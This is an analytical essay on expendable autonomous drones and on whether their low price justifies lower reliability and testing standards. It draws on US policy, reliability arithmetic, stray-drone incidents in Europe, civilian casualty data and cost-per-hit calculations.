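# Expendable autonomous weapons and the standard of reliability they must meet

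## Expendable weapons, autonomy and the case for a lower standard

An expendable autonomous weapon is an armed drone or similar uncrewed machine that its owner expects to lose and whose software does part of the flying or targeting. The war between Russia and Ukraine has made such weapons common. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and that drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. The United States is buying them too, and CSIS puts the 2027 budget request for the Pentagon's new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group at roughly $54 billion.

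Buyers of these weapons plan on losing many of them. Whether that justifies accepting more frequent failures and less testing before the weapons reach troops depends partly on the meaning of a few words that officials use loosely.

### Expendable, attritable and consumable

An expendable weapon flies only once. The usual example is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small craft whose pilot sees through its camera. In the attack version, the pilot steers the drone and its explosive charge into the target. Larger one-way attack drones also carry explosives into their targets, but over long distances. By CSIS's count, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles.

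In *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a survey for a Defense Department information center, Milonas, Knight and Hundman (2024) warn against confusing attritable weapons with expendable ones. An attritable aircraft is meant to return, but a commander may accept losing it more often than a crewed aircraft. One of their examples is the Skydio RQ-28A, a small scout drone that the US Army chose for short-range reconnaissance, at a price starting around $39,800. Another is the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a much bigger uncrewed jet that takes off with rocket assistance and lands by parachute. The Mitchell Institute (2020), an air-power think tank, put the Valkyrie's price at $2 million to $3 million with little equipment aboard and $10 million to $20 million with a fuller set, when an F-16 fighter cost about $70 million.

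"Consumable" is an accounting category. Armies track trucks and radios as durable property and have to account for missing ones, but they expect to use up ammunition. Since a Defense Department memorandum of July 2025, US forces have classed small drones as consumables, like ammunition. The category covers Groups 1 and 2, the two smallest US classes of unmanned aircraft, which weigh up to about 55 pounds. Because it is based on size, a scout drone that flies for months and an FPV drone that flies once can both be consumables.

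"Attritable" has the longest documented history of the three words. Milonas and colleagues trace its first official use to a 1999 report on the Predator, an early reconnaissance drone, by the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Nearly the same sentence already appears in DOT&E's *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System*, part of the office's annual report for fiscal 1998. The testers called the Predator attritable because each aircraft cost less than $3.5 million, and added that losing one over enemy territory would not compromise sensitive technology.

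The Air Force later built a scale around the word. Milonas and colleagues reproduce the scale from Gunzinger and Autenried's *Understanding the Promise of Skyborg and Low-Cost Attritable UAVs* (2021), a set of briefing slides. In 2023 the House of Representatives tried to limit prices through its version of the annual defense bill, which sorted Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, into three classes with a price ceiling on each, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force 'Very Opposed' to Lawmakers' Proposed Cost Limits for CCAs*.

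| Class | Uses (Air Force scale) | Cost (Air Force scale) | Tolerance of loss (Air Force scale) | House ceiling per uncrewed jet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expendable | One | Very low | Loss is certain | $3 million |
| Attritable | 1 to 100 | Low to medium, $2 million to $20 million | Varies | $10 million |
| Sophisticated ("exquisite" in the House bill) | Many | High | Very low | $25 million |

Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall objected that the categories did not match anything the service was building, and House and Senate negotiators removed the cost caps from the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *Authorization Conferees Remove HASC-Proposed CCA Cost Caps*. The Air Force's own goal was looser, at perhaps $34 million a jet or less, or about a third of the price of an F-35, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Officials Say They're Beating Cost Goal for CCA Drones*.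 An aircraft at that price would exceed the cap for even the House's "exquisite" class, whose loss the drafters thought unacceptable.

The term "attritable" is still used loosely. In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly. She spoke of using them for three to five years, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, stressed that attritable in this sense "is not expendable". But a year later, the only drone officials had publicly named for Replicator's first round was the Switchblade 600, a munition costing about $100,000 that circles until its operator finds a target and then destroys itself on it. DiNardo (2024), in *DOD tasked with defining use of 'attritable UAS'*, reported that a House subcommittee found the Pentagon's use of the term "ambiguous" and wanted a definition. In July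 2026, contributors to Small Wars Journal (2026) were still objecting to its use as shorthand for cheap and expendable.

Published accounts disagree about how reliable attritable aircraft should be. The Mitchell Institute reported that the Air Force used the term for aircraft that were to be cheap, short-lived and "highly reliable". The comparison was to a disposable cigarette lighter, which works nearly every time until the fuel runs out and is then thrown away. Milonas and colleagues hold that designers have to alter an aircraft's reliability, service life and maintenance to bring the price down far enough. But they also found, in September 2024, that the Defense Department had set neither a reduced reliability requirement nor a standard service life for attritable aircraft.

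The department may have written such a requirement since. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, its general policy on autonomy in weapons, has no lower tier for cheap systems, and its testing duties apply however a weapon is bought. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, but no revised text appears to be public yet. Also in June, a Senate committee approved a draft that would write the directive's review process into law and add testing criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

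### From remote piloting to target selection

"Autonomous" is a broad term. Most small attack drones still depend on a remote pilot, who watches the video feed and steers until impact. CSIS counts three to six people for a single FPV strike, including the pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the charge, and a commander who decides on the attack. These drones need a radio or cable link to the pilot, and most fall or drift away if jamming, a hill, distance or the curve of the earth breaks it.

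Autonomous navigation software holds a course without the pilot and, in better systems, without satellite positioning, for instance by matching camera images against a stored map. A person still has to find the target and carry out the attack.

With terminal guidance, the software also flies the last stretch. The operator picks a target on the screen, the software locks on, and the drone keeps homing even if the signal drops, as it often does close to the ground. According to Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 worked this way, with a person flying most of the mission and handing over control only for the final dive.

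In autonomous target selection, the software finds something that fits its target description and attacks it, with no person choosing that particular object. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radar emitters on its own from the early 1990s. A recent candidate is Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025 as able to select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS holds that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as autonomy. CSIS has in mind a drone that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike, while the Pentagon's definition requires much less.

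*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ..." If an operator can step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, the weapon is operator-supervised, but it still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A weapon with terminal guidance is therefore semi-autonomous as long as a person still decides what to hit.

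The Department of Defense uses "specific target group" to mean something like one particular formation of tanks, not a model of tank. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The definition does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one.

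The hardware also does not determine which class a weapon belongs to. Anduril, a US defense company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator supervising. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive said that a person still makes the final decision on each target. Just Security interprets this as operating a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomously. A change in the rules of use could move the drone from one class to the other without any change to the drone itself. This complicates testing, because the software may contain functions that are switched off under the current rules.

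### Reliability and testing

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it is meant to do, under stated conditions, for a stated time. A reliability figure means very little without the conditions and the time. For example, DOT&E found that Predator's mission reliability, the share of missions finished without the system forcing an abort, was 74 percent over deployments from March 1996 to December 1997. The average mission lasted 10.9 hours. For the 25-hour missions that the Air Force required, the testers predicted less than 50 percent.

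The drop follows from the extra hours in the air. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, the chance of flying for *t* hours without one is

R(t) = e^(−t/M)

where *M* is the average time between failures that affect the mission. By the end of the deployment the testers put *M* at 36 hours. That gives 74 percent for a flight of 10.9 hours and just under 50 percent for one of 25, so the simple model fits the published figures well. The Air Force's requirement was an *M* of 40 hours. Meeting it would have lifted the 25-hour figure only to about 54 percent, which is a modest standard, though it was a standard, and the testers held an aircraft they called attritable to it.

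The conditions matter just as much. DOT&E excluded weather-affected missions from the 74 percent, and these were nearly half of all the missions that commanders ordered. Someone planning a week of surveillance over Bosnia in winter would have needed a figure that included them.

The reliability of a type of weapon that flies only once is the share that work, since there is no average time between failures to measure. US policy defines failure broadly. The Department of Defense includes human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations among its causes. A drone with no faulty parts has still failed if jamming brings it down. So has one that commits an "unintended engagement", the department's term for the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack.

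Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification suits the real use. A system can pass verification and still be unsuitable for its real use. If a contract calls for software that can stay locked on a truck-sized object from 500 meters, engineers verify that by flying the drone at trucks on a range. They might validate it by asking whether "truck-sized object" is a sensible description of a target on a road that farmers and ambulances also use.

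In operational testing, ordinary users operate the weapon under realistic combat conditions. Engineering tests come earlier and usually examine one thing at a time; the Predator's included measurements of its radar signature and flights with a new engine. Its operational test was to consist of two five-day periods of continuous flying, with daily missions and tasks added at short notice, and an assessment of whether the pictures were useful to the people who received them.

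### The argument in three steps

The case for a lower standard is that losing a cheap weapon is tolerable, so a higher failure rate is also tolerable, and the weapon therefore needs less testing.

Manufacturers have publicly made a large part of the case for the first two steps. While the Air Force was developing its first attritable jets, FlightGlobal asked several of them how to build an aircraft that its owner can afford to lose. Andrew Glynn of Boeing spoke of getting "a good enough product at the right price". Mike Atwood of General Atomics argued that an aircraft that may fly only once has less need for backup systems than one designed to last 40,000 hours. None of those interviewed went on to the third step.

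Step 1 assumes that the weapon's price is a fair measure of the loss. This means that there is no crew to kill or capture, that nothing secret falls into enemy hands (the other half of the Predator testers' description), and that a replacement is in stock or can be built quickly enough. Step 1 also assumes that "cheap" has an agreed meaning, but the makers disagreed about it. Renee Pasman of Lockheed Martin doubted that anyone would really be untroubled by losing a $20 million aircraft.

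Step 2 extends the argument from losses the enemy inflicts to losses caused by the weapon's own faults, on the assumption that the two are interchangeable. Whether a drone crashes because its motor failed or because a gunner shot it down, the owner has lost it and launches another. On this view, the expected cost of failure is the failure rate multiplied by the price. If one flight in five ends in the loss of the aircraft, that comes to about $8,000 a flight for a $40,000 scout drone and $14 million for a $70 million fighter, so a failure rate that would be unacceptable in the fighter is only a nuisance in the drone.

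Someone who takes step 2 accepts that the finished drone, even with backups, will fail more often than a costlier one. Using cheap parts doesn't require accepting this, because backups can compensate for their failures. Steve Fendley of Kratos, which makes the Valkyrie, gave FlightGlobal the deliberately exaggerated example of replacing a $500,000 fuel valve, good for 5,000 hours, with three $50 valves good for 1,000 hours each, any one of which can keep the engine running. If each cheap valve had a 10 percent chance of failing on a given flight, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together on one flight in a thousand. Fendley also wanted an engine that was "super reliable".

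Step 3 assumes that the purpose of testing is to show that the failure rate is low enough. If a higher rate is acceptable, weaker evidence is sufficient, and money that would have paid for test flights can buy more drones. Step 3 also assumes that the faults that go into service undetected because of reduced testing are of the kind already accepted in step 2.

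## Losing the weapon versus harming the wrong target

Step 2 includes only the price of the lost weapon, which is reasonable when a second drone can replace the first. But if a drone goes astray and kills a farmer, a second drone cannot undo the death, and the loss falls on a family that had no part in the decision to buy cheap drones. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality.

### Five ways to fail

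A weapon fails its mission when it does not launch, flies properly but misses, or reaches its target but does not explode. In such a mission failure, the owner normally loses only the weapon and needs another attempt to hit the target.

A harmful failure injures or endangers people or property other than the intended target. A long-range drone that loses its way can carry a live warhead to a place nobody has looked at, whereas a near miss at least lands close to a place somebody has looked at and decided to attack. A drone can also explode too early, which mostly endangers the crew that arms and launches it. Finally, it can attack the wrong person or object, even if its motor, camera and fuze all work perfectly.

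| Failure | What the owner loses | Who else may pay | Does the weapon's price measure the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not launch or explode | The weapon and an attempt | Usually nobody, unless a live warhead lands near people | Yes, in most cases |
| Misses | The weapon and an attempt | Usually nobody, unless people are close to the target | Yes, in most cases |
| Flies somewhere else | The weapon and an attempt | People wherever it comes down | No |
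| Explodes too early | The weapon, and perhaps its crew | People near the launch site or under the route | No |
| Attacks the wrong person or object | The weapon, and sometimes its own troops | Whoever it hits | No |

A fuller version of the sum in step 2 has a second term:

expected cost per launch = (*f* × price) + (*h* × harm)

Here *f* is the chance that a launch wastes the drone, and *h* is the chance that it harms somebody or something it should not. If a $1,000 drone achieves nothing on 30 percent of its launches, wasted drones cost $300 per launch on average (the figures are invented). If one launch in 1,000 also wrecks a $500,000 house, that adds $500 per launch. Halving the drone's price cuts the cost of wasted drones to $150 per launch, but the cost of wrecked houses stays at $500. A low price is therefore a good reason to worry less about *f*, but not a reason to worry less about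 *h*.

A defender of step 2 could answer that cheap drones tend to be small and carry small charges, so their mistakes do less damage than a stray missile would. This is often true, but the damage depends on the size of the charge rather than the drone's price. A one-way attack drone can be cheap for its range and still carry enough explosive to gut an apartment.

US policy on autonomous weapons already takes into account the harm from hitting the wrong target. For weapons that need senior approval, the Department of Defense requires testing to a standard that suits the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, and the weapon's price is not among the criteria. The policy defines minimizing failure as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, so it does not require perfection.

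### Hard cases

Suppose an FPV drone dives at a tank, overshoots by 50 meters and explodes in an empty field. The crew has lost a drone and sends another. If the tank is at the edge of a village, the same overshoot could make the drone explode in someone's home. Suppose the drone overshoots on one attack in five, and a person is within reach of the blast on one overshoot in 500 in the field and one in ten in the village. It then hurts somebody on one attack in 2,500 in the field and one in 50 in the village.

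The acceptable miss rate for this drone therefore depends on where it flies. A commander could reasonably accept 20 percent over the field and refuse it over the village, so armies can use unreliable weapons with some care by restricting where they fly. But the commander has to know the miss rate to make that decision, which means someone has to have measured it.

Two drone crashes in Romania in August 2026 show how much the consequences of a crash depend on where it happens. On August 14, a drone came down in woodland near Luncavița, about five kilometers from the Ukrainian border, and hurt nobody, according to Fodor (2026), in *Drone crashes in Romania’s Tulcea County*. Ten days later, another fell some 50 kilometers inside the country and five meters from a house, as Europa Liberă Moldova's *O dronă a căzut la 50 km în interiorul României* reported. It turned out to carry no explosive,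 but residents within about 300 meters had to leave their homes temporarily, according to Popescu (2026), in *Drone crashes near home in Romania’s Vrancea County*.

Jamming is so common in this war that a drone unable to cope with it is unsuitable for its real use, even if its owner can fairly point out, when it crosses a border, that the enemy did the jamming. The owner also decides whether a lost drone flies on, lands or disarms itself. Under US policy, a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area must break off or ask its operator for instructions. An operator cannot answer over a jammed link, so the drone must break off. Equipment that does this safely costs money, and it will sometimes abandon an attack that would have succeeded. An army that leaves it out saves money on every drone but puts the neighboring country at risk.

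A drone under terminal guidance can hit the wrong target and still be counted as a success. For example, an operator might lock a drone onto an army truck and lose the signal for the last few hundred meters. The truck passes behind some trees, and the next truck the software detects belongs to a grocer. The drone hits it and explodes. The operator chose the right target, the hardware worked, and a tally of drones that struck a vehicle would include this one. Without the signal, the crew may never learn what happened.

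The Department of Defense classes some homing weapons as semi-autonomous on the understanding that crews use tactics to keep everything except the chosen target out of the "acquisition basket", the area the seeker searches when it switches on. Crews can probably do this on a track behind the front that only soldiers use, but they often cannot on a road with mixed traffic, where the same software is therefore more dangerous.

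When a drone attacks its own side, the army that bought it suffers the harm. The drone's price is a poor measure of that harm, because the army may lose soldiers or a vehicle worth hundreds of drones.

Even a dud can get troops killed if they were relying on it. If a platoon starts across open ground expecting a drone to destroy a machine gun on the far side, and the drone does not explode, a replacement helps only if it arrives before the gun opens fire. Interceptor drones, which Ukraine uses against incoming attack drones, face a similar time limit on every flight. If one misses and there is no time to send another, the attack drone can go on to hit its target. A high rate of duds and misses is therefore tolerable only where the crew can see that a drone has failed and has time to send another, and where the failed drone comes down away from people.

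### Drones that strayed across borders

Many weapons have strayed off course in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Most long-range attack drones fly to coordinates that their crews load before launch. Their crashes therefore provide evidence about navigation, jamming and air defense, but very little about software that picks its own targets.

In March 2026, Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea. On March 23, a Ukrainian drone crashed near Lake Lavysas in Lithuania. Two days later, one came down in a Latvian village and another hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant, without interrupting the power supply. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, attributes all three crashes to probable Russian electronic warfare. In May, a suspected stray drone damaged empty fuel tanks in Latvia. On May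 19, a NATO jet shot down another drone over Estonia, where the military reported heavy jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation, according to DW.

None of these drones killed or injured anyone, but they still caused serious disruption. Jamaica Gleaner's *Europe hit by stray Ukrainian drones* (2026) describes people in Vilnius sheltering in underground car parks and the Latvian government falling in a political crisis over the handling of the drones.

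The governments disagree about who was at fault. Ukrainian officials apologized and said that Russian interference had sent the drones off course, the Daily Herald reported. Ukraine has also accused Russia of directing them into Baltic airspace on purpose. Estonia's foreign and defense ministers publicly told Ukraine in May to control its drones better, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO shot down drone over Latvia. Russia’s electronic warfare sent it there*. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal that a drone navigates by, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. Either can send a drone over a border by accident, but spoofing could also do so deliberately, and a wreck alone is unlikely to show whether the crossing was intended.

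The worst of the Romanian incidents came early on May 29, 2026, when a Russian Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed, hit an apartment block in the city of Galați. It started a fire on the roof and injured a mother and her small child. The Romanian government first called this a deliberate Russian attack, then withdrew the claim during the investigation. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russian drone struck by Ukrainian air defences crashes into Romanian apartment block* (2026), it is more likely that Ukrainian air defenses hit the drone over the Danube and it veered off course. In that case, the drone may have been working properly when it was launched.

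The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that Romania's defense ministry had by then counted 28 Russian drone breaches of its airspace since Russia began attacking Ukraine's Danube ports. No earlier drone incident had hurt anyone in Romania, and many of the drones had landed in remote areas, according to WNYC's *Russian drone launched against Ukraine crashes in Romania, injuring 2*. One crash with injuries among a few dozen breaches is too little data to estimate a rate, but it suggests that empty countryside had protected Romanians more than anything in the drones' design had.

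The drone crash in Galați imposed costs on people with no connection to the launch, and the price of a Geran-2 does not include those costs. A family lost its apartment. *Family displaced by Russian drone crash to receive new apartment* (Dumitrescu, 2026) cites the mayor as saying that the family was due to receive a new one from Romina Gingașu, the wife of an Italian billionaire. The Romanian military scrambled two F-16s, and the government asked NATO for faster deliveries of anti-drone equipment.

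Incidents continued through the autumn. On September 1, Estonia's air force commander counted around a dozen drones near the border during a Ukrainian attack on western Russia. One entered Estonia but did no damage (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). On October 23, a Geran crashed near homes and an energy facility in Moldova, and Moldova expelled a member of the Russian embassy's staff in response (Murdoch, 2026, *Russian Geran drone crashes in Moldova near homes and energy facility*).

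A far deadlier crash took place in Russia in August 2026, when an attack drone came down on a Black Sea beach at Arkhipo-Osipovka and killed at least seven people, three of them children, according to Europa Liberă Moldova's *Șapte morți după prăbușirea unei drone pe o plajă din Rusia*. Jamming, air-defense fire, a mechanical fault or deliberate aim could each cause such a crash, but only a mechanical fault would be a failure of the drone's own parts.

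### Civilians killed by short-range drones

Short-range drones have killed many more civilians than stray drones have. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine recorded at least 395 civilian deaths and 2,635 injuries from short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas* reported that Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory caused 89 percent of these casualties, or 334 deaths and 2,353 injuries.

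The toll has risen since. In March 2026, short-range drones killed 66 civilians, more than any other type of weapon that month, according to UN figures reported by the Kyiv Independent. In October they killed 68 and injured 380, or 19 percent of all civilian casualties, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). The average over the first three years of the war was about ten deaths a month. The armies have used increasing numbers of these drones, so the rise in deaths does not show that the drones have become less accurate.

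Most of the deaths are probably poor evidence about reliability. If an FPV pilot sees a civilian on the video feed and attacks anyway, the drone has worked as intended, and a more reliable drone would have killed more people. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, argues that much of the harm from FPV drones is intentional. In other cases, a pilot may have mistaken a civilian for a soldier because the camera was poor, a human error that better equipment might have prevented. The UN's monthly summary breaks down casualties by weapon and region, but not by whether the harm was intended or whether a person or software was steering.

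People still make most of the decisions to attack. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine had made real progress with partial autonomy but that human oversight remained critical in engagements. Machine error therefore probably accounts for a small part of the total so far, though the finding concerns Ukraine's drones, and Russia's drones caused most of these casualties.

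The best-documented death toll from a drone with targeting software dates from July 6, 2026, when a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider, citing the New York Times, reported that operators had sent the drone toward that station and that its software, reportedly trained to recognize propane tanks, selected the target on the final stretch. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded short of the station. Nobody can cleanly attribute the deaths to deliberate attack or machine error, because operators chose the station but a navigation error determined where the drone exploded. A drone that worked better might have set off the propane and killed more people.

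According to the AI-written summary in the OECD's public database entry *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), the drone independently selected the gas station and struck it. Anyone counting cases from that entry would record a successful autonomous attack, but The Insider describes a drone missing a target that people had chosen.

The same database has an entry for the V2U, Russia's reportedly self-targeting drone. According to OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), whose summary is also AI-written, the drone has attacked groups of people, including at markets. If that is accurate, the software may have mistaken shoppers for soldiers, which would be an unintended engagement, or its operators may have deliberately sent it to look for crowds. The summary is compatible with both explanations.

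### Friendly fire

Documented cases of drones killing their own side are few, and their causes vary widely. In April 2011, a missile from a US drone appears to have killed two American soldiers in Afghanistan's Helmand province. *U.S. Soldiers Reportedly Killed In First-Ever Friendly Fire Drone Incident* (2011) attributed the deaths to confusion on the battlefield. The drone was not cheap, and people were flying it.

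Two Ukrainian soldiers died in Khmelnytskyi region on May 27, 2026, when the munition on an interceptor drone detonated, possibly too early, as they tried to repel a Russian attack. Investigators opened a criminal case and seized the control panels for analysis, according to Euromaidan Press' *Two Ukrainian soldiers died during Russian drone attack*. If the fuze was faulty, this is a clear example of a cheap weapon harming its own users, but the cause may also have been a handling mistake.

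In October 2025, a Russian drone dropped an explosive on a Russian soldier who was trying to surrender. *Russian drone kills own soldier attempting to surrender to Ukraine* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reported that Ukraine's military presented the killing as deliberate, which would mean the drone did not fail.

Drones also cause friendly fire by being hard to recognize. A Russian fighter pilot allegedly mistook a Ka-52 helicopter for a Ukrainian drone and shot it down, killing both crew members. It was at least the 17th Russian aircraft lost to friendly fire since 2022, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Shoots Down Its Own Helicopter*. In that case, the people defending against drones made the mistake. Russian units also shoot down their own drones because nobody has told them about friendly flights, but then only the drone is lost.

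None of these reports establishes that software selected a friendly target. This is weak reassurance, because few drones have been able to select their own targets and an army has little reason to publicize such a mistake.

### Why nobody publishes a rate of mistaken attacks

To calculate the rate of mistaken attacks, one would divide the number of unintended engagements by the number of attacks in which the same kind of mistake was possible, but neither number is public.

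To count the mistakes, an investigator has to know what the operator meant to hit, and usually only the operator's side knows that. The drone destroys itself and much of the evidence on impact. If terminal guidance took over because the signal dropped, there may be no video of the last seconds. In Galați, Romanian officials had full access to the wreck and the building and still got the cause wrong at first.

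Ukraine's 2024 trial of full autonomy shows how little an army may learn about its own attacks. Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front with software controlling their targeting, then used piloted drones to see what they had done. Tom's Hardware, reporting on a New Scientist interview, quoted a drone maker who described the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". An army can identify a burned truck from the air, but it is much harder to establish who was inside or what happened to the drones that left no visible result.

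Outside investigators have even less information. Russian authorities said that attacks in October 2026 killed at least 90 people in occupied parts of Ukraine and 59 in Russia. UN monitors had verified 12 deaths in occupied territory and, without access, could not check the vast majority of the Russian claims. The Institute for the Study of War notes that many strikes may never have been reported to official Ukrainian sources, or may not have met their threshold for verification. Some records are also false. Russian soldiers have passed off their own downed drones as Ukrainian ones to claim rewards, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies*, which cites The Moscow Times.

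The number of attacks is just as hard to find. Armies do not publish complete launch records, and even a total would not be enough, because operators may fly a drone model entirely by hand on one mission and let software steer the end of the next. Published hit rates do not solve the problem, since a miss counts the same whether it lands in a field or a house. Dividing civilian casualties by an estimate of launches would be worse, because the result would mix deliberate killings with accidents and leave out mistakes that hurt nobody.

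The defense bill that a US Senate committee approved in June 2026 would create a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. The repository could be used to count known mistakes by American weapons. To calculate an error rate, the Pentagon would also have to count launches and record how much of each attack the software controlled.

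## How large numbers make up for misses and multiply mistakes

An army with a large stock of cheap drones can launch another when one misses. The military argument for quantity is that, for the same money, many weapons with a modest chance of hitting can do more damage than a few excellent ones. But each extra launch is also another chance of hitting the wrong target.

### The argument over precise mass

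Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, calls the combination of accuracy and large numbers "precise mass". In the Second World War, fewer than 20 percent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets, so air forces had to drop a great many. From the 1970s, the United States built a smaller force around guided weapons. Few rivals could copy it because the satellites, aircraft and trained staff it needed were so expensive. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) argue in *Stealth and Scale* that better manufacturing, commercial satellites and advances in software have ended this near-monopoly. Prices have also fallen sharply, and Davis (2025) calculates in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that a satellite-navigation receiver costs 0.13 percent of what it did in 1980.

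The US and Israeli war with Iran in early 2026 gave Horowitz a second example after Ukraine. The first wave of American attacks included LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that engineers copied from Iran's Shahed-136 and the Pentagon fielded in 18 months. Iran fired thousands of its own drones at Israel, US bases and the Gulf states. In *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn put the price of an advanced Patriot interceptor at about $4 million and that of the drone it destroys at about $35,000. Lockheed Martin built only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, while the United Arab Emirates alone had counted 689 Iranian drones by March 2, shortly after the war began. Even a drone that is shot down can therefore help the attacker if it uses up a missile the defender cannot quickly replace.

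Horowitz and Schwartz conclude that a Shahed's low price makes even a 10 or 20 percent success rate "financially sustainable". They recommend a force in which cheap drones overwhelm the enemy's defenses and stealthy, expensive weapons destroy the main target. For this to work, factories must build drones faster than the enemy destroys them, a condition that Milonas and colleagues treat as the key attribute of attritable aircraft.

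Skeptics mostly accept that drones are cheap and deadly but doubt how much this achieves. *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* (Pettyjohn, 2024) rejects the idea of a revolution in warfare. Stacie Pettyjohn directs the defense program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Her report for CNAS (2024) found that the most consequential job for drones in Ukraine was gathering intelligence and finding targets, despite all the videos of drones crashing into tanks, and that drones survived no better than crewed aircraft. She does not object to quantity itself, and a year later she wrote that the United States would need more low-end drones and missiles to give it mass, according to CNAS.

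Paul Lushenko, a military scholar, called drones "strategically inconsequential" in The Conversation in February 2024. He accepted that they had won some battles and damaged Russia's Black Sea Fleet, but pointed out that after two years of war Ukraine had not driven Russia out of the Donbas and Russia had not broken Ukraine's will to resist.

Some of Lushenko's argument has dated. Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, and Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* attributes the gains largely to more drone operations. Plichta's *Precise mass in action* found that Ukraine's long-range attack drones did Russia severe harm between June 2022 and January 2025, although air defenses could shoot them down. Lushenko's main point has held up better, since even Horowitz and colleagues concede that Ukraine's improving drones may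 not make a settlement more likely.

Other armies also might not get the same results. Crispin Burke, a retired Black Hawk pilot, points out in *Small Drones, Big Limits* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that neither side in Ukraine controls the air, and that some experts attribute the drones' large share of casualties to a shortage of artillery shells. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, Salinas and LeVay (2026) ask whether drones dominate because the armies facing them move badly.

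These objections concern what an army gains from its hits. Whether cheap, unreliable drones are an economical way to achieve those hits is a separate question, and largely one of arithmetic.

### What a hit costs

Suppose, for illustration, that an FPV drone costs $1,000 and hits its target on 20 percent of launches. A crew then needs five launches per hit on average, and each hit costs $5,000. In general,

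cost per hit = *c* / *p*

where *c* is the price of a drone and *p* is the probability that it hits. Suppose also that a $100 guidance module would raise *p* to 50 percent. The drone now costs $1,100, the crew needs two launches per hit, and each hit costs $2,200. The buyer pays 10 percent more per drone and 56 percent less per hit.

If *c′* and *p′* are the price and the hit probability after an improvement, the improvement lowers the cost per hit when *c′*/*p′* is less than *c*/*p*. Rearranged, this becomes

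*c′*/*c* < *p′*/*p*

Reliability is therefore worth buying as long as it raises the hit rate by a larger proportion than it raises the price. The module raises the price by a factor of 1.1 and the hit rate by a factor of 2.5, so it easily meets this condition. It would still be worth buying if it raised the hit rate only to 23 percent, or if it cost $1,400 instead of $100.

A low price alone does not justify a poor hit rate, because this rule compares only the proportional changes in price and hit rate. An improvement that raises the price by 10 percent and the hit rate by 20 percent is worth buying for both a $1,000 drone and a $1 million missile.

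A drone's low price does matter in a narrower way, because a module costs about the same whatever drone it goes into. On a $200 drone, the $100 module adds 50 percent to the price, so it lowers the cost per hit only if it raises a 20 percent hit rate above 30 percent. On a $40,000 drone, it adds a quarter of one percent, so almost any improvement in the hit rate justifies the expense. The maker of a very cheap drone may therefore be right to leave out a part that belongs in an expensive one, but has to measure how many more hits the part would bring to know.

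Davis compares FPV drones with the Javelin, the US Army's shoulder-fired anti-tank missile. One Javelin costs as much as 130 FPV drones, so even if only one drone in ten succeeds, Davis estimates that the drones have 13 times the effect for the same money. This assumes that the Javelin always hits and that one drone hit does as much damage as one missile hit. If it took three drone hits to destroy a tank, the advantage would shrink from 13 times to about four. That is still a large advantage, but its size depends on how many drone hits are needed to destroy a tank, which the price comparison leaves out.

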